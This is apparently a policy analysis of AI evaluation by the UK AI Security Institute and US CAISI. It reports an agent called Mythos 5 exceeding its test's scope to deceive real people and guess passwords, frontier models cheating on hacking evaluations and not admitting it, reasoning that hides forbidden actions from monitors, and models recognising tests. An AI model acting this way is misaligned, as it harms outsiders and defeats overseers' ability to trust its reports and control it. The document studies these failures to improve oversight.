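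Anthropic and AISI agree on the main facts. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models showed much less of this behaviour. In its own earlier incidents, Anthropic had also found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated.

Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed to the newer models' better results, while AISI cannot rule out that the models recognised the test. The evidence published so far does not settle the question.

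The accounts may also differ on whether agents attacked AISI's systems. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic reviewed eight other runs and found Mythos 5 repeatedly guessing the password of "the evaluation computer" in six of them. In August, AISI had written that no agent tried to break out of its test environment or attack AISI's systems. Both statements can be true if that computer was part of the exercise, but XenoSpectrum does not make clear whether it was.

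The agreement between the two organisations is less reassuring than it would be if they had worked separately, because they shared and discussed their findings during the investigations. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its newer models are better, and AISI has an interest in drawing attention to the model's conduct rather than to the faults in its own test. However, AISI's August report discusses those faults openly.

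OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed similar incidents in 2026 in which their models reached real outside systems during other tests. Anthropic says that in its four cases, testers had wrongly told the models they had no internet access.

### What the incident adds to the evidence on loss of control

Researchers who study loss of control usually tempt the model to misbehave or tell it what to do. In Palisade's self-replication experiment, for example, agents copied models to other computers because the researchers had asked them to. In AISI's test, nobody asked Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, and the people it tried to deceive were real. AISI wrote that it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

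The incident also makes AISI's sabotage tests less reassuring. In the tests published in April, the Claude models did not sabotage safety research unprompted. Mythos 5 was not among them, but its conduct in July shows why good behaviour in one kind of work may not carry over to another. An agent could be a reliable research assistant and still attack outsiders when it gets stuck on a hacking task.

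The agents' cooperation also matters for oversight. Ending a run normally ends that agent's activity, but here one agent left accounts and instructions that others later used. To stop such behaviour, operators may have to find and remove what an agent has left on other people's websites, as AISI did with GitHub's help.

The incident is closest to a "deviation", the mildest grade on the scale that Uuk and colleagues describe, and was not a loss of control in the strict sense. Once staff knew what was happening, they shut everything down within an hour, and AISI does not report that any agent resisted. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably trying to complete its assigned task, though they found its motives hard to establish. The evidence does not suggest that its goal was to escape human control.

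The incident is weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use, because customers do not normally give an agent a very difficult hacking challenge, open internet access and a version of the model without cyber classifiers. AISI noted that the models were not on sale in the form it had tested. It also had only a few cases and could not tell how likely the behaviour would be in other settings.

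AISI added that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. But Anthropic (2026) describes a related case involving matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After a maintainer rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind. This single case shows that agents can pressure people outside a test, but not how often they do.

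The July incident may be more informative about use inside AI companies and testing bodies, where staff sometimes run models with fewer safeguards and more access than customers get. AISI itself drew attention to this risk. An agent that exceeds its authority in a research setting could cause harm before the public gets the model.

### What AISI got wrong, and what it changed

AISI's job is to find dangerous behaviour before it can affect the public, but this test exposed members of the public to it. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models improved. All its other evaluations already had detailed network controls, so the tests designed to bring out a model's full hacking ability had the loosest limits on where the model could go.

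AISI had already reported two warning signs. In April, it said that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite precautions. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned actions, it reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Both results gave reason to expect that agents would explore beyond the intended task, though not that they would attack strangers.

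Nobody was monitoring the runs live for this kind of behaviour. The alert on 28 July came from general security monitoring, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. AISI thinks monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

In August, AISI promised several changes:

- Staff would have to justify internet access for each evaluation, and cyber ranges would get detailed network controls.
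- New monitoring would watch evaluations as they ran and be able to block actions outside the permitted scope.
- Extra checks would confirm that each task was correctly specified and that an agent could solve it by the intended route.
- AISI would search past evaluations for similar behaviour that it might have missed.

AISI had made some of these changes by October. According to Anthropic's assessment, open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. Järviniemi and colleagues report that AISI has strengthened its testing systems, introduced monitoring during evaluations, and is still expanding this work. On 1 October, AISI published an account of its security changes and the work that remained.

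Restricting internet access during a test may make a model appear less capable than it would be in the hands of real attackers, who can look things up and download tools. AISI hopes that finer controls will keep most of the realism, for example by letting agents reach what they need for a task without letting them contact strangers.

According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's system for reviewing transcripts after a run would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of Anthropic's incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem acceptable. A real-time monitor that relies on an agent's explanations could fail in the same way. Unusual network traffic triggered AISI's alert in July, so the alert did not depend on what the agent wrote about its intentions.

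AISI also planned an outside review by METR. In August, the two organisations were still deciding what it would cover, and by the October analysis AISI was sharing the transcripts and relevant access with METR. Järviniemi and colleagues studied only the models' alignment, so an outside review would be especially useful if it also covered AISI's decisions about internet access, instructions and monitoring.

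## How far can the test results be trusted?

The published results are better evidence of what models can do than of what they cannot or would not do. If a model takes over a simulated network without cheating, it had the ability to do so. If it fails, the testers may have used poor prompts or stopped it too soon. If it behaves well, that may be because it recognised the test.

Outsiders can check only part of the institutes' testing. AISI and CAISI publish many of their methods and scores, but they keep their most sensitive tasks private, and no outside group appears to have rerun those tasks.

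### Errors in both directions

Some errors make a model look less capable or less dangerous than it is, and others do the opposite.

| Source of error | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Weak prompts, poor tools or a small token budget | Ability looks too low |
| Refusals, broken tools or wrong answer keys | Ability looks too low |
| Deliberate underperformance | Ability looks too low |
| Cheating or leaked answers | Ability looks too high |
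| Tasks easier than reality, such as networks without defenders | The danger of a real attack looks too high |
| The model suspects a test of its behaviour | Misbehaviour looks too rare |
| The model thinks nothing it does is real | Misbehaviour may look too common |
| Few attempts | Either |

Errors in the first three rows matter most when someone uses a low score as reassurance. Testers can reduce the first two with more effort. For example, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* reports that marking errors in a customer-service benchmark made agents look overconfident, because some lost marks for correct answers. Removing the faulty tasks improved the agents' scores for predicting their own success.

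Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out, because a model that hides an ability gets the same score as one that lacks it. Searching what models wrote, as UK AISI did for its Trends Report, may miss it. The institute has also compared ten methods of detecting underperformance.

### AISI's study of cheating

In July 2026, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of cheating in its hacking tests. The study defines cheating as breaking a task's rules, or going outside its scope, to reach the goal by a route the task was not meant to allow. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

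AISI used another language model to monitor the agents' reasoning and actions for cheating. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating they had found by hand. It may still have missed cases, so AISI treats its figures as minimums.

All five models in the study tried to cheat in some runs, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

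| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Some agents searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked systems other than the target, including the one they were running on, or probed the test software for the answer. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

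The percentages count attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. AISI says its staff read transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations, and that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated the results. But this assurance depends on the staff's ability to spot cheating.

Asking the models whether they had cheated was not a reliable check, because they did not consistently admit it. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, and they may have misunderstood the rules.

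Reading the models' reasoning was not enough to catch cheating either. Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes, and The Decoder reports that it wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model's reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model took it anyway. AISI can often catch cheating by combining manual review with its automated monitor, but it expects these methods to become less effective as models improve. They also take time, which testers may not have if a developer is about to release the model.

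AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, but five models from two companies are not much evidence. By contrast, NIST cites a study by Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more on impossible versions of common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated in most cases. The results may differ because a model can finish an impossible task only by cheating, whereas most of AISI's tasks have a legitimate solution.

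### How much cheating can change a score

In 2025, CAISI searched its past transcripts for cheating. It used a wider definition than AISI's, counting any solution that exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works. A model can cheat in this sense without breaking a stated rule. For example, on one set of hacking tasks, models crashed the target server by flooding it with traffic or using a similar attack, instead of exploiting the flaw they were supposed to use, and the automatic grader accepted this.

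This kind of false success made up at least 4.8% of all runs on that benchmark, according to NIST. On two public benchmarks, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, each type of cheating that CAISI found accounted for 0.1–0.3% of runs. These figures are lower than AISI's partly because they count only cheating that worked. Even 4.8% of all runs can matter, because it can be a much larger share of the successes. If a model appeared to solve 24% of the tasks, a fifth of its successes would be false.

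The way evaluators score cheating can greatly change a result. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when attempts to cheat counted as failures, and more than 270 hours, about 24 times as long, when they counted as successes.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, so cheating doesn't inflate a model's score. But the score may then be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it properly. METR also thinks the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, so clearer rules could make results more accurate and comparisons fairer to models that do the tasks as intended.

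### Can models tell that they are in a test?

AI models can often tell tests from real use, at least when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), whose team included two AISI researchers, gave 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use and asked them to judge which were which.

The researchers measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen example of real use. Guessing would score 50%, and perfect recognition 100%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest.

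These scores may overstate how often models notice a test without being asked. They also depend on which real conversations the researchers use, because all the models rated conversations from some systems as more test-like than those from others. A model could hide its awareness by answering dishonestly, and the study did not check for this.

A model may also pick up signs of a test without mentioning them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open-weight models and found a pattern in each that distinguished test questions from real conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it suspected a test. The pattern might partly reflect differences in style between the test questions and the conversations. Even so, a transcript that never mentions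 a test is weak evidence that the model was unaware of one.

Agents can also look for evidence about their test environment. In April 2026, AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside one of the institute's sealed test environments. The agent identified AISI by name from network settings and security certificates. It also worked out an employee's full name from a username and reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research from a list of model names. AISI tightened the environment after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to get the same information.

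AISI had told the agent to find out as much as it could about where it was and why, so agents may not do this during ordinary tests. But the experiment does show that hiding a test is difficult. Even removing every clue may not work, because an unusually empty environment can itself suggest a test.

### Why awareness matters more for tests of tendency

When a model knows it is being tested, the results reveal much less about how it behaves when unobserved than about what it is able to do. Knowing about the test may help the model cheat, but it does not give the model an ability it lacks, so honest successes are still good evidence. Low ability scores are less trustworthy because the model may have done badly on purpose.

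When a test measures how a model tends to behave, good results could come from a well-behaved model or from one that behaves well only when watched. Testers then have to guess how the model would act elsewhere, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports. Li and colleagues cite experimental evidence of this problem. In several studies, researchers altered the internal activity associated with test awareness, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

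Test awareness also seems to be most common where it most undermines the results. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. The rate was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being in a test.

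The same difficulty affects AISI's comparison of Mythos 5 with the newer, better-behaved Claude models after the July incident. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, far less often than the newer models' reasoning did. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of the test.

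Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse, if it does things in a simulation that it would not do to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay of the July attack because it recognised simulations too often to trust the results. They still advise testers to take misbehaviour seriously when a model says that nothing is real, because Mythos 5 had said the same about real people in July.

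More realistic tests would help. In one comparison, models from 2025 did little better than chance at telling ordinary tasks staged in AISI's software for testing coding agents from staff members' real work. But a scenario that tempts a model to misbehave is harder to disguise, and the models in AISI's later sabotage tests recognised, when asked, that their scenarios were tests.

### What ten attempts can show

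Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, once in ten attempts, and the newer version of Mythos Preview completed it six times. The Wilson method, which works well for small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval for each model's true success rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of attempts that succeeded, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. One success in ten attempts gives a range of about 2% to 40%, and six in ten gives 31% to 83%. The ranges overlap, so both models could in principle have a true success rate of 35%.

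Two models can differ in ability even if their ranges overlap. If these two were equally good, a difference of five or more successes would occur by chance about 6% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. That result is suggestive, but it is not strong evidence by itself that the models differ.

A model that scores zero in ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 28%, so an attacker who kept trying might well succeed.

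If the success rates stayed the same over 40 attempts, the ranges would narrow to about 4–23% and 45–74% and no longer overlap. A full attempt with Anthropic's Opus models cost about $85, so 30 more would cost about $2,550. That is little for a government body, but testers with only a few days' access may not have time. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that saves computing by stopping tests once their estimates are precise enough and continuing the others.

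More attempts would not show how well a model does on company networks in general. For that, AISI would need more ranges.

### How much can outsiders check?

Outsiders can inspect and use many of UK AISI's tools. It released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in April 2024, and later added Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of tests. Other open tools help researchers read transcripts or run experiments on controlling AI agents. CAISI explains some of its methods on a research blog, and its evaluation reports give scores for individual benchmarks, some of which are public. Li and colleagues released both their software and their data, so others can repeat their study.

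AISI and CAISI share much less about their most sensitive work, including private hacking tasks and AISI's tests on dangerous biology. Governments can also classify results. A researcher can use Inspect to run the same kind of test as AISI, but can't repeat AISI's exact test without the tasks it used.

Agreement between separate tests is the best available substitute for repeating a test. AISI and CAISI each found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, using largely separate sets of isolated challenges. METR, AISI and CAISI have all found cheating in their own evaluations. Such agreement makes it less likely that a finding comes from one faulty task, but it cannot confirm an exact score, and testers who use similar methods may make the same mistakes.

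Outsiders have seen the underlying records of the July incident. A small number of researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the full transcripts, and a larger group could read versions with sensitive details removed. Anthropic's analysis and METR's planned review re-examine the same evidence but don't repeat the test. METR's review will be more credible on the model's conduct because Anthropic made the model.

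### The argument over secrecy

Critics say tests offer the public little reassurance if the public cannot examine them. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* criticizes AI testing for being done in private with little outside auditing, and contrasts it with the clinical trials that US law requires for new drugs. The article mainly criticizes companies that test their own products, but part of the criticism also applies to government testers. If an institute publishes only selected results, readers cannot know whether the unpublished ones were more worrying.

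The online essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that testing before release wrongly requires the public to show that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe. It quotes AISI's statement that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". AISI and its critics agree on this limit, and no test result, published or secret, is enough to call a model safe.

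The institutes have good reasons to keep some material private. Details of a biology task or a working jailbreak could help someone cause harm. Published tasks also lose their value as tests, because the answers can end up in a model's training data or an agent can look them up. CAISI found agents searching the internet for solutions to public hacking challenges. NIST also cites work by Scale AI, which found models looking up benchmark answers online. The models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

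This is a strong reason to keep tasks and attack methods private, but it does little to justify withholding basic statistics, such as the success rates missing from AISI's laboratory studies.

Cryptography might let outsiders check some facts about a test without seeing the model's parameters or data. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* calls for repeatable tests by third parties and for records that reveal any tampering. These could prove which model a tester ran and what it did. They would not prove that the tasks were realistic or that the testers had brought out the model's full ability, so someone independent would still have to examine the test.

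## How independent are the institutes of the developers they test?

Governments fund AISI and CAISI, so neither has to please AI companies to keep operating. But both need a company's permission to test a closed model before release or with its safeguards off, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with developers. AISI has still published findings that embarrassed developers, especially in 2026. Outsiders cannot tell how many other findings it softened or withheld, and they know even less about CAISI.

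An institute can be independent in some ways and not in others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as testing in which evaluators use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, data and access. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep testing as new models appear. An institute free to publish anything would still not meet this definition if a company could deny it access to the next model.

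For AISI and CAISI, outsiders can check five things, at least in part:

- who pays for the tests
- who grants access to the models, and on what terms
- who sees the results first, and whether they can change or delay them
- where the staff come from, and where they go next
- what else the institute and the company do together

### Who pays?

The British government started AISI with £100 million, about ten times the budget of its US counterpart, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). AISI now puts its funding at £66 million a year. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts AISI's total government backing at £360 million and CAISI's 2026 funding at about $10 million. At the newspaper's exchange rate, AISI's annual funding is roughly nine times CAISI's.

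No public document suggests that developers pay either institute for evaluations. Many private evaluators are paid by the companies they assess, which can create conflicts of interest (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes independence as a lack of "commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers. The institutes largely meet the commercial part of this standard, but their access agreements make the contractual part harder to meet.

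Companies do help fund one AISI programme, the Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025 to support outside research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the first backers, with Amazon providing computing for the researchers, and OpenAI later added a grant. This support does not pay for AISI's tests, but the programme relies partly on companies whose models AISI evaluates. A dispute with one of them could therefore threaten the programme's funding as well as AISI's access to models.

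### Who grants access, and on what terms?

AISI's access dates from a Downing Street meeting in May 2023. TIME reports that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to agree to let a government team test their models before release. In June he announced that they would give "early or priority access", a phrase that left the technical details open.

Officials first asked for the models' weights, which would have let them examine the models much more deeply. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and handing them to one government would have encouraged others to ask. Officials dropped the request once they realized they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and they privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. According to TIME, they believed it was far more important to keep the companies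 friendly than to risk losing access.

AISI and the companies also had to agree on privacy, because AISI was going to test models on the companies' own computers, where employees might watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and AISI agreed not to enter classified information. AISI largely has to trust the companies to keep their promises. To address a related problem, CAISI began working in March 2026 with OpenMined, a non-profit, on technical ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

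Some developers did not keep the early promises. In 2024, a committee of MPs found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee called on the next government to name any company that had refused, Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), no one is required to tell Parliament or the public about a refusal. The public could therefore think AISI had chosen not to test a model when the developer had refused.

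The main agreements since 2023 are these:

| Date | Public body | Companies | Main terms made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | AISI's predecessor | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | "Early or priority access" for research and safety |
| August 2024 | CAISI | Anthropic, OpenAI | Access to major new models before and after release |
| 2025 | UK government | Anthropic, OpenAI, Cohere | Broad memoranda that include commitments to work with AISI |
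| December 2025 | AISI | Google DeepMind | Shared data and joint research papers |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Testing before and after release, including classified tests |
| May 2026 | AISI | Microsoft | Joint research on testing methods and safeguards |

The 2024 US agreements were memoranda of understanding, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes as a framework for formal collaboration. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* attributes the changes to instructions from the commerce secretary and the president's AI Action Plan.

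Edwards reports that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and that specialists from other agencies can take part in the evaluations through the TRAINS task force. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

Neither the full text of CAISI's agreements nor AISI's detailed testing terms appear to be public. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much time the testers get, whether a company may review or delay a report, or how either side can end the arrangement. Governments could publish these terms without revealing anything about a model's design or a dangerous test.

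Access can also stop at short notice. In September 2026, the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Kelly reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

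Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority, the power to decide what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, control over the money, computing, data and model access that a test needs. AISI has a lot of design authority, since it chooses which risks to test for and writes many of its own tasks. It also has secure funding, but it does not control access to closed models, so it cannot insist on running a test it has designed for an unreleased model.

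Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators with authority over design but not infrastructure never had more than partial independence. The sample is small and AISI is far richer than any of those projects, so the comparison is rough. The researchers also found a similar imbalance between the institutes. In the international network's three published joint exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for the 2025 exercise, but there is no record that it ran a model.

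### Who sees the results first?

Developers often see AISI's findings before the public does, because AISI tries to report problems while there is still time to fix them. Security researchers do the same when they find a flaw in ordinary software, since publishing it too early would help attackers. A tester can give a company advance notice and remain independent, as long as the company cannot rewrite or block the findings.

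There is no public evidence that a developer has rewritten or blocked an AISI or CAISI report, but this is not very reassuring because the terms are secret. TIME reported in January 2025 that AISI often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. In May 2026, The New York Times found that AISI still kept much of its research private and shared it only with certain government agencies and companies, so some developers know more about its findings than the public does.

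A company can also publicise a government tester's conclusions itself, as Anthropic did when it reported CAISI's favourable verdict on Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Readers would have learned more from CAISI's own account of what it tested and what it failed to break.

AISI has become more open about individual models. Its December 2025 Trends Report did not name models or companies, but its 2026 studies of sabotage and cheating name the models and give a rate for each. AISI also published its own analysis of the July incident, but it discussed the findings with Anthropic first, and readers cannot tell whether that changed the emphasis.

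### Where do the staff come from, and where do they go?

Several of AISI's leaders came from the companies it tests. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, left the company in October 2023 to become AISI's chief technology officer, taking a large pay cut, according to TIME. Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, by contrast, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, where he was a senior AI officer.

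AISI would find it hard to avoid hiring from the industry, because few people elsewhere have worked on frontier models. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models, which limited their study of the July incident. Former industry employees can at least explain how such training generally works.

The danger is regulatory capture, in which a body that should oversee an industry comes to serve it instead. AISI is not a regulator, but a testing body could be captured in the same way. This can happen without bribery or even conscious favouritism, because people who have spent years at AI companies may share the companies' view of which risks matter and how much testing is enough. Kalkar and colleagues warn of "ideological capture" as well as capture by industry, and argue that evaluating models on the companies' terms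 encourages a narrow, developer-centred idea of what evaluation is for.

Higher pay at AI companies may also weaken testers' independence. AISI staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there, which suggests that they believe in the work. But a tester could multiply their income by later moving to a company, and one who hopes to do so might avoid antagonizing developers.

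Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic after leaving government in 2025, but others have not moved to developers. After Irving left AISI, he called for developers to pause, a view unlikely to appeal to a company looking to hire him. Leung gave up her full-time posts in September 2026 for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). These few prominent careers reveal little about other staff. Figures on where people go after leaving, and how long they must wait before joining a company they tested, would be more useful.

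The best-documented case is that of Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, a technology investor who was an early backer of Anthropic. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a public register last updated in February 2025, sets out what he agreed to do:

- He sold his shares in Anthropic and in two other AI companies within the institute's scope, Conjecture and Lakera.
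- The sale price reflected what the shares were worth when he became chair in June 2023, so he gained nothing from later events.
- He arranged to receive no personal gain from his shares in a fourth company, Stability AI.
- He stays out of purchasing decisions that involve companies in which he has a financial interest, and may not share confidential information with his outside businesses.

The sale cost Hogarth a large financial gain. According to The New York Times, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for a valuation of $900 billion by May 2026, or 225 times as much. Hogarth's shares would have grown by less than that, because new investment dilutes earlier investors' ownership. Even so, a chair who still held them would have had a very large financial interest in Anthropic's reputation.

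Hogarth has remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm. He agreed to take no part in its decisions about companies directly within AISI's scope and to hold no direct economic interest in those companies. The register allows an exception for passive minority holdings in a collective fund. These rules deal well with his financial interests, but they cannot remove the friendships and habits of thought that come with a career in technology investment.

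### What else do the two sides do together?

AISI and the companies also do research together. According to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), AISI's agreement with Google DeepMind provides for shared access to data and joint publications. The subjects include how to monitor a model's written reasoning, how people relate emotionally to AI systems, and AI's effect on the economy. AISI also worked with Anthropic on what Beaumont describes as the largest study so far of data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.

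Such projects can produce knowledge that AISI could not get alone. For example, only a developer can show how its methods for monitoring reasoning work on its own unreleased models. But co-authors need each other's cooperation to finish a paper, and AISI might damage the relationship if it published a harsh evaluation of the developer's model before the paper was done.

The agreements with Microsoft deal more directly with testing methods. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft says it will work with CAISI to develop ways to probe AI systems for unexpected behaviour and misuse, including "shared frameworks, datasets, and workflows". It will also work with AISI to study how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them.

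If CAISI tested a Microsoft model with a dataset that Microsoft had helped write, the company would know the questions in advance. It could also steer the work, deliberately or not, towards risks that its products handle well. Adan and colleagues' framework suggests that influence over the rules of a test, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, matters more than contributing individual tasks. Microsoft's announcement does not make clear whether CAISI will use the shared material in official evaluations. CAISI could reduce the problem by keeping a separate, private set of tasks for those evaluations.

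Participants in a workshop on AI risk took the firmer view that the same organisation should not provide services to developers and later audit them, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). AISI comes close to doing this in its safeguards work, where it advises companies on defences that it then tests again. A tester who has helped design a defence may be slower to see its faults, or may want it to succeed. Unlike a consultant, though, AISI does not depend on fees for this work, and it earns credit for finding new weaknesses.

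### Has dependence on access made the testers gentle?

The main charge against the institutes is that a tester who can lose access has a reason to go easy on the company that grants it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how this could happen. Developers take part voluntarily and strongly influence the terms. Outside assessors need good relations with developers to see future models, so they may feel pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that put that access at risk, even if nobody makes a threat. Bad publicity could also lead assessors to soften critical conclusions.

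Irving acknowledged part of this while he was still AISI's chief scientist. He told TIME, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," and thought this was hard to avoid in a "purely voluntary regime". He did not say that AISI had softened a result, but his comment and the officials' retreat over model weights in 2023 show that the pressure is real.

The British government has its own reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. TIME notes that the companies can expand or withdraw investment that ministers hope will help the economy. Early access to models is also a source of national pride. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called Britain's access to frontier models before release "really, really unique" and said only the United States also had it, according to IT Pro's *Reports*.

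However, AISI has published many results that a company would rather not see. The joint UK-US report of November 2024 found that testers could routinely get around the safeguards of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By May 2026, according to The New York Times, AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and had recently taken about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Later that year, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations and that Mythos 5 had deceived real people, which suggests the institute is not afraid to upset OpenAI or Anthropic.

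Some findings are less awkward for the company than they sound. AISI's conclusion from its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview concerned small, weakly defended company networks. CEPA, a think tank on European policy, presents the evaluation more broadly, as a warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. Anthropic had already announced that the model was too dangerous for general release, so AISI's results largely supported the company's account. They also publicized how capable the model was. Published jailbreaks can suit a company too, if it has already fixed them.

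Findings about a model's behaviour are better evidence of independence, because deception and sabotage have no marketing value. The results on Mythos 5 are especially strong evidence because AISI also admitted its own faults in the same case. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident and restarted most of its testing only around the beginning of October. Its openness about these failures makes it somewhat more believable that it would also be open about a company's.

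The most damaging finding for a developer would be about its own conduct, for example that it ignored a warning from AISI or released a model that testers thought was not ready. AISI does not appear to have published such a finding. Companies may not have behaved this way, or AISI may regard such judgements as outside its job. But a lenient tester would also be most likely to stay silent about a developer's conduct, and AISI reports little about how companies respond, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

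Unpublished tests raise a similar problem. AISI tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its release, but the public learned of this only when TIME reported it in January 2025. Two people with knowledge of the test said it had found no significant new risks, which would mean AISI was not hiding bad news in that case. By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models, and many of the results have never been published with the model's name. A list of every model tested, with dates and the subjects covered, would show how selective the published results are.

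CAISI's independence is harder to judge. Its most detailed public evaluations in 2026 were of Chinese open-weight models, which it can test without permission. American models appear in them mainly as a comparison and usually come out ahead. CAISI may be publishing this way to protect its access to American companies, but it may also be following instructions, because comparing US models with those of adversaries is one of its official tasks. An exception to this pattern is the security flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, though much of the public detail came from OpenAI.

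#### Has a finding changed or delayed a release?

OpenAI and Anthropic both strengthened their safeguards in response to what the institutes found by attacking those safeguards. OpenAI also credits external testing in general with shaping its deployment decisions. The safeguard changes are evidence that the companies take at least some of the institutes' results seriously.

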